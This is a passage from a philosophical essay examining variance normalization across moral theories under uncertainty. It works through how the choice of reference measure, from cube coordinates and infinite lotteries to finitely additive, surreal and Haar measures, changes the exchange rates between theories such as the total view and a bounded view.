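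Var(x) = k/(k+2) − k²/(k+1)² = k / ((k+2)(k+1)²)

Var(x²) = k/(k+4) − k²/(k+2)² = 4k / ((k+4)(k+2)²)

r² = 4(k+1)² / ((k+4)(k+2)).

| Quantity with a uniform distribution | k | Exchange rate r | Best side (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side | 1 | 1.03 | 0.52 |
| Area of a face | 2 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Volume | 3 | 1.35 | 0.68 |

The plinth she chooses if volume is uniformly distributed has more than twice the volume of the one she chooses if side length is, although her credences and the two utility functions are the same in both cases. The choices differ because a uniform distribution of volumes puts most of the weight on large cubes. For large cubes, x² changes faster than x, so its standard deviation is larger relative to that of x, and v is divided by a larger number.

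The change of description is also equivalent to a change in credence. An agent with credence p in u maximizes p·r·u + (1 − p)·v, so her choices depend only on the product of r and the odds p/(1 − p). Switching from side to volume multiplies r by 1.31, which has the same effect on her choices as raising her credence in u from 50% to about 57%.

Seven percentage points may not seem like much. But the effect is larger if v is a sharper function. Replace −x² with −x^20, a penalty that is negligible until the plinth nearly fills the space (at x = 0.8 it is still only about 0.01). The same integrals give

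r² = 400(k+2)(k+1)² / ((k+40)(k+20)²),

so r is 0.52 if side is uniform and 1.19 if volume is. Switching now has the effect of raising the credence in u from 50% to 70%.

If she can have a plinth of any size, the change of description makes little difference. Her best side moves only from 0.82 to 0.86, because the penalty is so steep near x = 1. The effect is larger if the gallery offers her only a full-size plinth or none. Both functions put these two options exactly one unit apart, so with equal credences u prevails if r is above 1 and v prevails if r is below 1. She leaves the space empty if she thinks in terms of sides, where taking the plinth requires a credence in u of at least 66%, and takes the plinth if she thinks in terms of volumes, where 46% is enough.

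### The whole set of exchange rates

In the original example, with v = −x², making x^k uniform gives best sides between about 0.35 m and 1 m, since r² approaches 1/2 as k shrinks to zero and 4 as k grows. Other coordinates can give a smaller best side. If 1 − (1 − x)^100 is uniform, nearly all the weight is on tiny cubes, r is 0.04 and the best side is 2 cm.

We can use an elementary argument to find every exchange rate that some coordinate would produce. Let u and v be any two continuous, nonconstant utility functions on a closed interval of outcomes.

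Requiring the measure to be uniform in some coordinate excludes almost nothing. For any probability density f that is continuous and positive between the ends of the interval, let F(x) be the probability that f assigns to outcomes below x. F is smooth and increasing, so it can serve as a coordinate. Its derivative is f, so by the change-of-variables rule the density of F(x) is f/f = 1. Every such density is therefore uniform in its own coordinate F.

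The next step is to write the variance in terms of pairs of outcomes, as in the voting argument for equal variance. If a and b are two independent draws from the measure, then

mean of (u(a) − u(b))² = 2·(mean of u²) − 2·(mean of u)² = 2·Var(u).

The exchange rate r = sd(v)/sd(u) therefore satisfies

r² = mean of (v(a) − v(b))² / mean of (u(a) − u(b))².

For each pair (a, b), let q(a,b) = |v(a) − v(b)| / |u(a) − u(b)|, with q infinite when only the denominator is zero. We exclude pairs for which the numerator and denominator are both zero. Let m be the infimum of q over the remaining pairs (the largest number that q never falls below) and M the supremum (the smallest number that q never exceeds, or infinity if there is no such number).

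Since |v(a) − v(b)| is at least m times |u(a) − u(b)| on every pair, the average of its square is at least m² times the average of |u(a) − u(b)|², so r is at least m. By the same reasoning, r is at most M. r could equal m only if q were m on almost every pair and therefore, by continuity, on all of them. Then v would be a constant multiple of u or −u, plus another constant. The two functions would represent either the same preferences or opposite ones, and all measures would give the same exchange rate.

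In every other case, the attainable exchange rates r are exactly the values strictly between m and M. For a pair (a, b) with q(a,b) close to M, a density can put nearly half of its weight in a narrow peak around a, nearly half in a narrow peak around b, and the tiny remainder over the whole interval so that it stays positive. Two independent draws then land in different peaks about half the time, and otherwise they nearly coincide. So Var(u) is close to (u(a) − u(b))²/4, Var(v) is close to (v(a) − v(b))²/4, and r is close to q(a,b). The same construction with a pair for which q is close to m gives a density with r close to m. As the first density is gradually blended into the second, both variances change continuously and Var(u) never reaches zero, so r passes through every value in between.

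For the plinth with v = −x²,

q(a,b) = |a² − b²| / |a − b| = a + b,

which ranges from 0 to 2. The exchange rate can be anything between 0 and 2, and the best side, r/2, can be anything between 0 and 1. Variance normalization with an unspecified measure excludes only the two extremes.

The same holds for functions other than squares. Suppose that u rises smoothly, v falls smoothly, and the loss in v per extra unit of u, which is −v′/u′, grows steadily along the interval. Then m and M are the values of −v′/u′ at the two ends. With equal credences, the best compromise is the point where −v′/u′ equals r, so again every interior point is the best compromise under some measure, but neither end is under any.

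The credences still impose their own limit. If the agent's credence in u is only 1/4, the best side is r/6, which is at most a third of a metre under any reference measure.

### What equal variance guarantees

At the exchange rate r, u outweighs v on a pair of outcomes if the difference in u counts for more than the difference in v, which happens when q(a,b) is less than r. An exchange rate is strictly between m and M exactly when q is below r on some pairs and above it on others. So whatever the measure, equal variance guarantees that neither function outweighs the other on every pair. Conversely, any exchange rate with this property results from variance normalization under some measure, so equal variance guarantees nothing more if the measure is left free.

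This guarantee still has some value, because it prevents a theory from winning every dispute merely because someone wrote it down in large numbers. But range normalization offers the same guarantee, so the guarantee is no reason to prefer variance normalization. Between the outcomes that u ranks best and worst, the normalized difference in u is 1 and the difference in v is at most 1. The reverse holds between the outcomes that v ranks best and worst. For the plinth, range normalization sets r = 1, as does variance normalization if x^0.87 is uniform.

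The guarantee also doesn't apply to the pairs the agent will actually face. With v = −x², she prefers the larger of two plinths exactly when their sides add up to less than r. Suppose she uses the measure that is uniform in side, so r is 1.03, but works in a gallery where no plinth may be more than 10 cm high. The sides of any two plinths then add up to at most 0.2, so the difference in u always counts for at least five times as much as the difference in v, and she always takes the largest plinth on offer. In a gallery where every plinth is between 90 cm and a metre, v outweighs u on every pair, and she always takes the smallest, even though the two functions have equal credence and equal variance throughout. As a commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* observed, actual decisions mostly concern local changes, so cases like these may be common.

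Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would not regard this as a defect. They want a theory to be able to treat some decisions as more important than others, and give the example of telling a lie, which might matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. Normalizing separately within each decision would remove that difference. MacAskill and colleagues see no loss in removing it, because they use the method only between theories that can't be compared. On either view, a theory can have equal influence over all conceivable outcomes and still have none over the choices that come up in practice. How often that happens depends on how the reference measure compares with those choices, which equal variance does not constrain.

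### How far ordinary descriptions agree

A defender of variance normalization could object that nobody describes a cube by 1 − (1 − x)^100. People use side, area or volume, and the exchange rates for these were 1.03, 1.22 and 1.35. Few people know their credences in moral theories to within seven percentage points, so a difference of this size may be tolerable. If the gallery offers two plinths with sides drawn at random, the side and volume measures lead to opposite choices about 26% of the time. (Drawing the plinths at random by volume makes it 22%. The frequency of disagreement needs a measure too.)

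This reply has some mathematical support. Suppose that two reference measures never differ by more than a factor of C in the weight they give to any region of outcomes. The variance of u is the smallest possible mean of (u − c)² over constants c, so it differs by at most a factor of C between the two measures, and so does the variance of v. The ratio of the variances therefore differs by at most a factor of C², and the exchange rate by at most a factor of C. For example, if all reasonable measures are within a factor of 2 of each other in the weight they give to each region, their exchange rates are also within a factor of 2, whatever the utility functions are.

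But the uniform measures on side and volume don't agree to within any fixed factor. Cubes with a side of up to 1 cm get a weight of one in a hundred if side is uniform and one in a million if volume is. This makes little difference for u = x and v = −x², since neither function changes much among the tiny cubes. If v is instead (1 − x)^20, which is close to zero except for small cubes, the choice of measure matters more. With side uniform, r is 0.52, the same as for x^20, because the two functions are mirror images. With volume uniform, r is 0.046, which is 11 times smaller. To take the full-size plinth instead of none, the agent now needs a credence in u of 66% if side is uniform and 96% if volume is. If the exponent is 200 instead of 20, the exchange rates differ by a factor of 110.

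Ordinary descriptions can also differ in how much detail they include. Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* treats an agent's options as policies, which specify what to do in every possible situation. Suppose there are two equally likely situations, each with two actions. The choice of action affects only u in the first situation and only v in the second, and the two actions are worth 0 and 1 to the affected function. With equal weight on the four policies, u and v each have variance 1/16. Now suppose that in the second situation the agent will read a proposal that is equally likely to be in blue or black ink. The colour doesn't affect either function, but there are now eight policies because the agent can choose a different action for each colour. Half of the policies do this, and their values of v are halfway between the lowest and highest. The variance of v falls to 1/32, so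 after normalization each unit of v counts for about 1.4 times as much as before. With a hundred equally likely colours, it would count for ten times as much.

Armstrong calls this a big worry because it means one cannot divide the world into relevant and irrelevant variables and ignore the irrelevant ones. Range normalization is unaffected, just as it was unaffected by duplicates. A companion post, *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, suggests that having a measure makes it more reasonable to disregard the problem of duplicated options. A measure helps less here because the policies that respond to the ink are new options, not copies of old ones, so dividing up the old weights doesn't determine their weights. The agent could give them zero weight, which would restore the original exchange rate, but she would have to decide which details are irrelevant before choosing the measure.

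### Rare extremes

The disagreement is worst when most of a theory's variance comes from a few extreme outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) tests variance normalization on artificial agents facing the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless the agent diverts it towards one. The test uses two theories, utilitarianism and deontology. In one version, the agent can also invoke a "doomsday" that harms a great many people. Neither theory ever favours this option, but adding it makes the agent do nothing in many situations where it would otherwise divert the trolley. Doomsday increases the variance of utilitarianism more than that of deontology, so after normalization utilitarianism has less influence on the choice between the other two actions.

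A simplified version shows how much the weight of the extra option, doomsday, affects the agent's choice. Suppose utilitarianism assigns −5 to doing nothing, −1 to diverting the trolley and −1,000 to doomsday, while deontology assigns 0, −1 and −10. If doomsday has no weight and the other two options have equal weight, the agent diverts the trolley whenever her credence in utilitarianism is above 50%. If all three have equal weight, she needs a credence above 96%. The threshold is 93% when doomsday has a weight of one in a thousand, 65% at one in a hundred thousand, and 53% at one in a million.

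MacAskill and colleagues accept that normalizing within a single decision makes the choice depend on options that nobody would take, but they doubt that this is a serious problem. In elections, voters can exploit such dependence by misstating their preferences, whereas a person considering a moral theory can see how it ranks the options. Normalizing over all possible options would remove the dependence on the menu, because doomsday would be included whether or not it was available. But the weight given to doomsday would still determine how much influence utilitarianism has in ordinary trolley cases.

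The same difficulty affects a case that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use against range normalization. Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism with bounded values, ranging from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. She can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. The absolutist theory sorts nearly all options into two classes, permissible and forbidden, so range normalization makes the lie count for as much as the whole distance between the utilitarian extremes. Sophie would have to tell the truth, they point out, even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%. They conclude that range normalization fails to give the theories equal say and that variance does better, since the utilitarian extremes are rare.

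How much better depends on how rare they are. Suppose that half of all options by weight are forbidden. The absolutist theory puts its two classes one unit apart, so its standard deviation is 1/2. Suppose also that utilitarianism gives options a value close to zero, except for a share ε of the total weight, which is divided equally between the two extremes. Its standard deviation is then about 10¹⁰·√ε lives, and one lie counts for as much as 2 × 10¹⁰·√ε lives. If ε is one in a million, a lie counts for as much as twenty million lives, and Sophie must still tell the truth. To save a family of four, she may lie only if 0.99 × 4 is greater than 0.01 times the value of the lie, so the lie must count for fewer than 396 lives. That requires ε to be below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. We cannot tell by intuition whether the share of all options that would affect ten billion people is above or below that figure.

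## Countable and unbounded sets of outcomes

The side of a plinth has too many uniform measures, one for every coordinate. But a world could contain any whole number of people, and no probability measure gives every whole number the same weight.

To prove this, suppose that each of the numbers 1, 2, 3, … has probability c. By countable additivity, these probabilities add up to the probability of the whole set, which is 1. But if c is 0, they add up to 0, and if c is positive, their sum exceeds 1 after finitely many terms.

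The same proof applies to any infinite list of outcomes. Philosophers usually discuss it as a fair lottery with a ticket for every whole number, and Wenmackers (2023) connects it with a dispute about probability in cosmology. In *Fair Infinite Lotteries*, Wenmackers and Horsten (2010) list four things we expect of a fair lottery: every ticket has the same chance, every set of tickets has a probability, that probability is the sum of the chances of the tickets in the set, and renumbering the tickets changes nothing. A fair lottery with 90 tickets has all four properties, but an infinite one cannot, so anyone who wants a uniform reference measure on an infinite list has to give up at least one of them.

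### Equal chances of appearing on a menu

No prior over finite menus can give every option the same positive chance of appearing. Variance normalization could perhaps have used such a prior instead of a uniform measure over outcomes, since an agent usually chooses from a finite menu. The proof above doesn't rule this out, because many options can be on the same menu, so their chances don't have to add up to 1.

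If every menu is finite and probabilities are countably additive, the options 1, 2, 3, … cannot all have the same probability c > 0 of being on the menu. Suppose they did, and let Fₙ be the event that the menu contains at least one option numbered n or higher. Fₙ occurs whenever option n is on the menu, so its probability is at least c. Each Fₙ contains Fₙ₊₁, so by countable additivity the probability that all of these events occur is the limit of their separate probabilities, which is also at least c. But if they all occur, the menu contains options with arbitrarily high numbers and is therefore infinite. Since every menu is finite, this has probability 0, which contradicts c > 0.

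The general fact behind this argument is the reverse Fatou lemma. For events, it states that the probability that infinitely many of them occur is at least the upper limit of their individual probabilities. For any positive threshold, only finitely many options can therefore have a chance above it, so the chances must shrink towards zero along the list. This rules out similar chances as well as equal ones.

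The voting-power argument for equal variance does not assume equal chances, so this result does not undermine it. The symmetry between options in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* concerns only how the options on a given menu score under the agent's existing credences. A separate prior, P, determines which menus come up, and it can favour some options over others to any degree.

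The theorem's other main assumption, that options appear on menus independently of one another, helps to define an ordinary probability measure over the options. If the options' chances of appearing had an infinite sum, a menu would be certain to contain infinitely many options (by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma). Menus are finite, so the sum must be finite, and dividing each chance by it gives the measure. For theories whose values don't vary with the menu, the quantity that the theorem equalizes is proportional to the variance under this measure.

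Without independence this can fail. If the menu always consists of options 1 to K, and K is at least i with probability 1/i, then option i appears with probability 1/i. These probabilities sum to infinity, so no rescaling turns them into a probability measure. The theorem thus provides a proper reference measure, but never a uniform one, and P alone determines that measure's shape.

### Counting up to a limit

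The obvious way to approximate a uniform measure is to stop counting somewhere. Consider worlds with N equally happy people, and give each N from 1 to M the weight 1/M. Let one candidate utility function be the total view, u = N, and the other a bounded view, v = 1 − 1/N, on which more people always make a world better but its value never reaches 1. The variances are

Var(N) = (M² − 1)/12

Var(1 − 1/N) = (1/M) Σ 1/n² − ((1/M) Σ 1/n)²,

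where both sums run from n = 1 to M. Between a world of 10 people and a world of 20, u differs by 10 and v by 0.05. Dividing by the standard deviations gives the normalized differences:

| Limit M | Standard deviation of N | Standard deviation of 1 − 1/N | Difference, total view | Difference, bounded view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 28.9 | 0.117 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 2,887 | 0.0128 | 0.0035 | 3.9 |
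| 1,000,000 | 288,675 | 0.00128 | 0.000035 | 39 |

The two views carry similar weight in this comparison at M = 100, but at M = 10,000 the bounded view carries over a thousand times as much as the total view. For large M, the standard deviation of N is about 0.29M and that of 1 − 1/N is about 1.28/√M, so the relative weight of the total view falls in proportion to M^(−3/2) and approaches zero as M grows.

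Both views rank 20 people above 10, so the change of weight makes no difference to that choice. It can change the choice when the views disagree about risk. Suppose the agent can have 10 people for certain, or toss a coin for 5 people or 100. On the total view, the coin toss is better by 42.5. On the bounded view it is slightly worse, with an expected value of 0.895 against 0.9. With equal credences and M = 100, the normalized differences are 1.47 for the toss on the total view and 0.04 against it on the bounded view, so she tosses the coin. With M = 10,000 they are 0.015 and 0.39, so she takes the 10 people. She switches when M is about 1,100. At M = 1,000,000, she would need a credence of over 99.996% in the total view to toss the coin.

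The total view loses weight because raising M adds ever larger worlds, which widen its range of values. On the bounded view, these worlds are nearly equal in value, so its standard deviation shrinks and normalization magnifies the small differences that remain.

The exchange rate is very sensitive to the choice of a finite cutoff M, and raising M from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰ changes it by a factor of 10¹⁵. A cutoff could be defended on physical grounds, since the universe presumably has room for only so many people, but a physical limit on population is hard to estimate to within ten orders of magnitude. The cutoff would also have to cover every option that the agent considers possible, which is a much looser limit than the physical one.

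### Giving up countable additivity

Instead of stopping at M, one could keep the whole list and weaken the axioms. Bruno de Finetti held that probabilities need to add up only over finitely many disjoint sets. Every whole number can then have probability 0 while the set of all of them has probability 1. Kadane and O'Hagan (1995), in *Using Finitely Additive Probability*, worked out when probabilities assigned to some subsets can be extended to a measure of this kind on every subset. The condition is that if no point lies in more sets from one collection than from another, the first collection's probabilities must not have the larger sum. This allows a measure that gives the multiples of each positive whole number k probability 1/k.

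Such measures exist, but they are no use for comparing the total view with the bounded one. Every finite set has probability 0, so a theory that assigns value 1 to a world of exactly seven people and 0 to every other world has mean 0 and variance 0, although it isn't constant. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues could set constant functions aside because those never affect a decision. This theory does affect decisions when the agent can bring about the seven-person world, and normalizing it requires dividing by zero.

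The bounded view also has zero variance. For any small ε, it assigns all but finitely many worlds a value within ε of 1, so the variance is below ε². The total view has infinite variance, because N exceeds any given number with probability 1. A finitely additive uniform measure therefore gives the same limit as the truncation method and provides no exchange rate between the two views.

Some functions do have a positive finite variance. A theory that values worlds with an even number of people at 1 and the rest at 0 has a standard deviation of 1/2. But for functions like this, which keep varying however far along the list one goes, "uniform" no longer picks out a single measure. In *Uniform Distributions on the Natural Numbers*, Schirokauer and Kadane compare three possible meanings. The strictest requires the probability of a set to equal its natural density, which is the limit of the set's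 share of the first n numbers as n grows, whenever that limit exists. A weaker one requires that shifting a set along by one place not change its probability. The weakest requires that, for every m, the numbers that leave a given remainder when divided by m have probability 1/m. They prove that each requirement implies the next but is not implied by it.

Even the strictest meaning of "uniform" doesn't determine the probability of every set. Schirokauer and Kadane consider a set built from blocks that double in length, with the first half of each block in the set and the second half out. The set's share of the first n numbers keeps swinging between 1/2 and 2/3, so it has no natural density. They show that the strictest measures can give it any probability from 0 to 1. A theory that values exactly the worlds in this set could therefore have any standard deviation from 0 to 1/2. Under the shift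 requirement, even a set with natural density 1/2 can have any probability from 0 to 1. Under the weakest requirement, a set with natural density 1 can have probability 0.

*Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* narrows the choice with a stronger condition, weak thinnability. This condition determines the probability of every set in a restricted family, which includes some sets without a natural density. That helps with utility functions that need only those sets. But the probabilities also agree with natural density, so finite sets still have probability 0 and the bounded view still has no variance. Lauwers (2009), in *The uniform distributions puzzle*, proves that a measure of this kind on all sets of whole numbers cannot be constructed explicitly, because its existence depends on a form of the axiom of choice.

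### The order of the list

Wenmackers (2024) points out in *On the limits of comparing subset sizes within ℕ* that natural density also depends on the order in which the items are listed. In the usual order, the even numbers have density 1/2. If we list two odd numbers before each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, …), they have density 1/3, though the list contains the same numbers. Another order could give them density 1/100, which would reduce the standard deviation of the theory that values even populations from 0.5 to about 0.1. Variance normalization would then give each unit of that theory about five times as much weight.

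The possible worlds or policies an agent might consider have no familiar order, as whole numbers do, and sorting them by population, date or description length could give different densities. This is the discrete counterpart of the choice between side and volume.

No additive probability measure can ignore the order altogether. Renumbering can turn the even numbers into the multiples of three, or into the numbers that leave remainder 1 or remainder 2 when divided by three. If renumbering changed no probabilities, these three sets would each have the same probability as the evens. Since together they make up the whole list, that probability would be 1/3. But renumbering can also exchange the evens and the odds, so the probability of the evens would also have to be 1/2. Wenmackers and Horsten therefore give up the neutrality of labels, while John Norton keeps it and gives up additivity. In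 his logic for infinite lotteries, as Wenmackers describes it, every infinite set whose complement is also infinite is "as likely as not". Like his treatment of the cubes, this logic cannot yield a mean or variance.

Finite additivity allows every option an equal chance of being on a finite menu. If K is chosen with a finitely additive uniform measure and the agent is offered options 1 to K, every menu is finite, yet each option is on the menu with probability 1, because K exceeds any given number with probability 1. The earlier proof fails here at the step that takes a limit of nested events. *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2026) gives an example of the reverse, a sequence of trials in which an event has probability 0 on each trial but probability 1 of happening on some trial.

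These probabilities are poor guides to action. If two people draw numbers independently from the infinite lottery, then whichever number we look at first, the other is larger with probability 1. Schirokauer and Kadane mention that an agent with merely finitely additive probabilities may even pay not to see data. They still consider the added flexibility natural, and for some statistical purposes it may be. But a reference measure has to give variances that an agent can divide by, and these measures fail to do so for some of the simplest utility functions.

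### Infinitesimal probabilities

Wenmackers and Horsten give each ticket a probability that is greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. To find the probability of a set of tickets, they take its share of the first n tickets for n = 1, 2, 3, … and treat the sequence of shares as one number in an extended number system. A free ultrafilter specifies which sets of positions in a sequence count as "almost all" of them, and two sequences represent the same number if they agree at almost all positions. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number, α. A single ticket's share of the first n tickets is 1/n (once n is large enough to include it), so its probability is 1/α.

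Formulas that hold for every finite M carry over to α. The variance of N becomes (α² − 1)/12, and the variance of 1 − 1/N becomes an infinitesimal close to 1.64/α. The theory that values only the seven-person world has a variance close to 1/α. None of these variances is zero, so the agent can always divide each utility function by its standard deviation. The standard deviation of the bounded view is about 1.28 times that of the seven-person theory, which gives a usable exchange rate that finite additivity could not supply.

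The exchange rate between the total view and the bounded view, however, is infinite. The normalized difference between 10 people for certain and the coin toss is infinitesimal on the total view and infinite on the bounded view. The agent must therefore refuse the toss if she has any credence in the bounded view, even one in a trillion. Likewise, a tiny credence in the seven-person theory would override every consideration about whether populations are even or odd. Equal say was meant to prevent a theory the agent hardly believes from dominating her choices in this way.

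The probabilities also depend on the ultrafilter. The odd-numbered tickets have probability 1/2 if α is even and 1/2 + 1/(2α) if α is odd, and the ultrafilter determines whether α is even or odd. Wenmackers and Horsten regard all ultrafilters as equally good and describe the differences between them as infinitesimal. The differences are infinitesimal for sets with a natural density, but not for others. As n grows, the share of the first n numbers that begin with the digit 1 keeps moving between 1/9 and 5/9, and the probability of drawing such a number can be infinitesimally close to either value, depending on the ultrafilter. Wenmackers's later article includes a set whose share swings between values near 0 and values near 1, so the choice of ultrafilter can make drawing a number from that set almost certain or almost impossible.

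The most recent proposal, Harris's *Discrete Distributions and Their Limit Theorems in the Surreal Numbers* (2026), needs no ultrafilter. It gives each whole number the probability 1/ω, where ω is a specific infinite number in John Conway's surreal number system. An explicit formula gives the size of any set that repeats periodically from some point on. The even numbers have probability exactly 1/2, and the odd numbers other than 1 have probability 1/2 − 1/ω. Harris proves that this is the only assignment on these sets that is additive, counts finite sets correctly, gives the set of all whole numbers size ω and treats all remainders alike.

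This removes the arbitrariness for any utility function that takes finitely many values, each on such a set. But treating remainders alike presupposes a numbering of the outcomes, and the seven-person theory still has a standard deviation of about 1/√ω, so its exchange rate with a theory about even populations is still infinite. The problem comes less from the choice of number system than from trying to spread weight evenly over an infinite list, which gives any theory concerned only with a finite part of the list a zero or infinitesimal standard deviation.

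### Infinite variance

An agent who gives up uniformity can use an ordinary probability measure, under which large worlds have less weight. *Think of a Number* (ThatsMaths, 2020) describes one family of such measures for choosing a random whole number, in which the probability of N is proportional to 1/N^s for some s greater than 1. The distribution becomes flatter as s approaches 1. All these measures are countably additive and give every N a positive weight. Under them, the bounded view always has a positive, finite variance, but the total view may not.

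Take s = 3. The mean of N is finite, about 1.37. The mean of N² is proportional to

Σ N² · (1/N³) = Σ 1/N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …,

which grows without limit, so the variance is infinite. If we read division by infinity as giving zero, the total view has no influence. Otherwise the method simply has no answer. Slightly larger exponents give very different results for the comparison between 10 and 20 people:

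| Exponent s | Standard deviation of N | Difference, total view | Difference, bounded view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.54 | 18.7 | 0.34 |
| 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 0.23 |
| 3.01 | 9.1 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| 3 | infinite | 0 | 0.22 |

The total view dominates this comparison at s = 4, but its influence vanishes at s = 3. An agent would need firm opinions about how quickly the weights of enormous worlds decline, and it is hard to see what could justify them.

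A theory whose variance is infinite over all worlds can keep its influence when very large worlds are included. With s = 3, the sum grows extremely slowly. If the agent excludes worlds of more than 10¹⁰⁰ people, the standard deviation of N is about 14 and the normalized difference is 0.73, over three times that of the bounded view. A uniform measure with the same limit would have made the total view negligible. So limiting N works much better when the weights already decline steeply, although the answer still depends on both the limit and the exponent.

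Utilities that grow exponentially produce the same problem under measures that decline much faster. In the St Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and a player who needs k tosses, which happens with probability 1/2^k, gets 2^k units of utility. Each k therefore contributes 1 to the expected utility, which is infinite. If the prize is 2^(k/2) instead, the expected utility is only about 2.4, but the squared prize is again 2^k, so the variance is infinite. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider a method based on the mean absolute deviation as an alternative to the variance. This method could handle the second game but not the first.

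### How many unbounded theories a measure can accommodate

These results qualify the claim by MacAskill and colleagues that, given a measure, their method can normalize many unbounded theories, which range normalization cannot do. They are right that extreme values must become rare fast enough. But under the weights 1/N^s, the method can normalize the total view, their main example, only if s is greater than 3. So whether the total view is one of these theories depends on the measure.

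Armstrong's "exponential" utilitarianism is harder to accommodate. If average welfare is fixed at 1, its squared values are 4^N, so no exponent s makes its variance finite. Weights proportional to t^N make it finite only if t is below 1/4, meaning each additional person reduces a world's weight by more than three quarters.

If a measure gives positive weight to infinitely many options, some theory has infinite variance under it. One example is a theory that assigns the value 1/√mₙ to each option n with positive weight mₙ. Each of these options contributes mₙ · (1/mₙ) = 1 to the mean squared value, so the variance is infinite. This also limits the theorem behind the voting-power argument. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a normalization fair if it gives every theory the same finite expected impact. With infinitely many possible options, no method can do this for every conceivable theory,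 because rescaling an infinite variance never makes it finite. They note that such expectations can diverge and add an assumption to keep them finite, so the theorem has to be read as covering only theories with finite variance.

A defender can reply that nobody has credence in every conceivable theory. For any list of theories, even an infinite one, some measure gives them all a finite variance. We can make the weight of option n proportional to 1/2ⁿ divided by 1 + Bₙ, where Bₙ is the largest squared value that any of the first n theories gives it. From the i-th option onwards, option n then adds less than a constant times 1/2ⁿ to the i-th theory's mean squared value, which is therefore finite. But this measure depends on which theories are on the list. If the agent later takes a faster-growing theory seriously, she may have to change the measure, and with it the exchange rates between all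 the theories she already had. A measure chosen on other grounds, such as the agent's prior, may not give her theories finite variances. If it gives any positive weight to worlds with infinitely many happy people, the total view's variance is undefined.

A finite variance doesn't limit an unbounded theory's influence either. Suppose we use the weights with s = 4, and the agent has a credence of one in a million in the total view and the rest in a view that values a world of N people at 1/N, so that fewer people are better. On the second view, the normalized difference between a one-person world and any other is at most 6.7. On the total view, each additional person adds about 1.9 normalized units. The total view therefore determines the ranking of the one-person world against any world with more than about 3.6 million people.

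Worlds that large hardly affect the variance because their combined weight under this measure is less than 10⁻²⁰. Yet the Earth's actual population is over two thousand times that size. A measure centred on populations of billions would raise the threshold but could not remove it, because a bounded function can contribute only a bounded amount to the other side of the comparison.

With narrow normalization, which MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer, the problem arises within a single decision. Suppose the menu lets the agent create any number of people. Under a suitable measure over this menu, the total view has a finite variance, which gives it an exchange rate with the view that values a world of N people at 1/N. But the credence-weighted sum then increases without limit as N grows, so whatever number she picks, a larger one scores higher. Variance normalization puts the two theories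 on a common scale, which range normalization cannot do, but it doesn't determine how many people she should create.

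## Symmetry and formal rules for choosing a measure

Counting each item on a finite list equally can be justified without appealing to ignorance, because it gives the only probability measure that stays the same however we permute the items. Kass and Wasserman (1996) note this in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, a survey of how statisticians choose prior probabilities. This suggests that we can look for a reference measure on larger sets of outcomes by identifying changes that ought to make no difference and requiring the measure to stay the same under them.

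### Groups that determine a measure

Suppose the outcomes are the directions in which a statue could face. If we divide the circle into n equal arcs, a rotation carries each arc onto the next, so any measure that rotations leave unchanged must give every arc weight 1/n. This holds for every n, which fixes the weight of any arc. The uniform measure on angles is therefore the only one that rotations leave unchanged.

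The same argument works for infinite sequences of coin flips, or for endless histories in which each day goes either well or badly. The changes now reverse the results of any chosen set of flips. A sequence can begin with n results in 2ⁿ ways, and reversals carry the sequences with one beginning onto those with any other, so each beginning has weight 1/2ⁿ. This is the measure for independent flips of a fair coin. These sequences have a uniform measure even though there are more of them than there are whole numbers, which have none.

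In 1933 Alfréd Haar proved a theorem that explains the difference. A group is a collection of changes that includes the reverse of each change and the result of making any two in succession. Haar showed that each group in a large class, the locally compact groups, has a measure that the group's changes leave unchanged, and later work showed that this measure is unique up to a constant factor. Its total is finite exactly when the group is compact, which means roughly that repeated changes never lead off towards infinity. Rotations and reversals form compact groups, but shifts along a line or of the integers do not. The Haar measure is length for shifts along a line and counting for shifts of the integers. Both have infinite totals, so no constant factor can make the total 1.

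Haar's theorem starts from a group, and the same set of outcomes can have several. Any infinite sequence of heads and tails, read from the left, splits uniquely into the blocks H, TH and TT. Replacing H by TH, TH by TT and TT by H at any chosen positions in the sequence of blocks generates another compact group on the same sequences. Its Haar measure gives each block weight 1/3, so the first flip is heads with weight 1/3 instead of 1/2. The theorem applies equally to both groups, although flips are surely more natural units than these blocks.

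The agent also cannot choose the group by asking which transformations leave the value of every outcome unchanged. If no rotation changed a theory's values, the theory would be indifferent between all directions and would have no variance to normalize. The reason for treating a rotation as irrelevant must come from something other than the candidate utility functions.

Some symmetry groups are too small to determine a measure. *The Principles of Probability* gives an example about a rod in which indifference requires only that the distribution be symmetric under reflection. A theorem in the same work shows that, for Bertrand's chords, symmetry under rotation is compatible with any answer from 0 to 1. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes 1968) gives the rule of thumb that the group determines the measure if it has as many independent parameters as the problem does.

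Other groups are large enough but not compact, as in Jaynes's example of an unknown probability of success, θ. He imagines a crowd of people with conflicting opinions about θ who all receive the same evidence. By Bayes' theorem, this multiplies everyone's odds, θ/(1 − θ), by the same factor. If the crowd as a whole is completely ignorant, he argues, its distribution of opinions should stay the same. The logarithm of the odds must then be uniform, so θ has a density proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)].

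This density has an infinite total. Statisticians can tolerate that because one observed success and one observed failure turn it into a proper probability distribution, but a reference measure needs a finite total from the start. If we cut the density off where the odds reach M to 1 either way, then as M grows, half the weight collects near θ = 0 and half near θ = 1. If the outcomes were proportions between 0 and 1, the variances would, in the limit, depend only on the two extremes.

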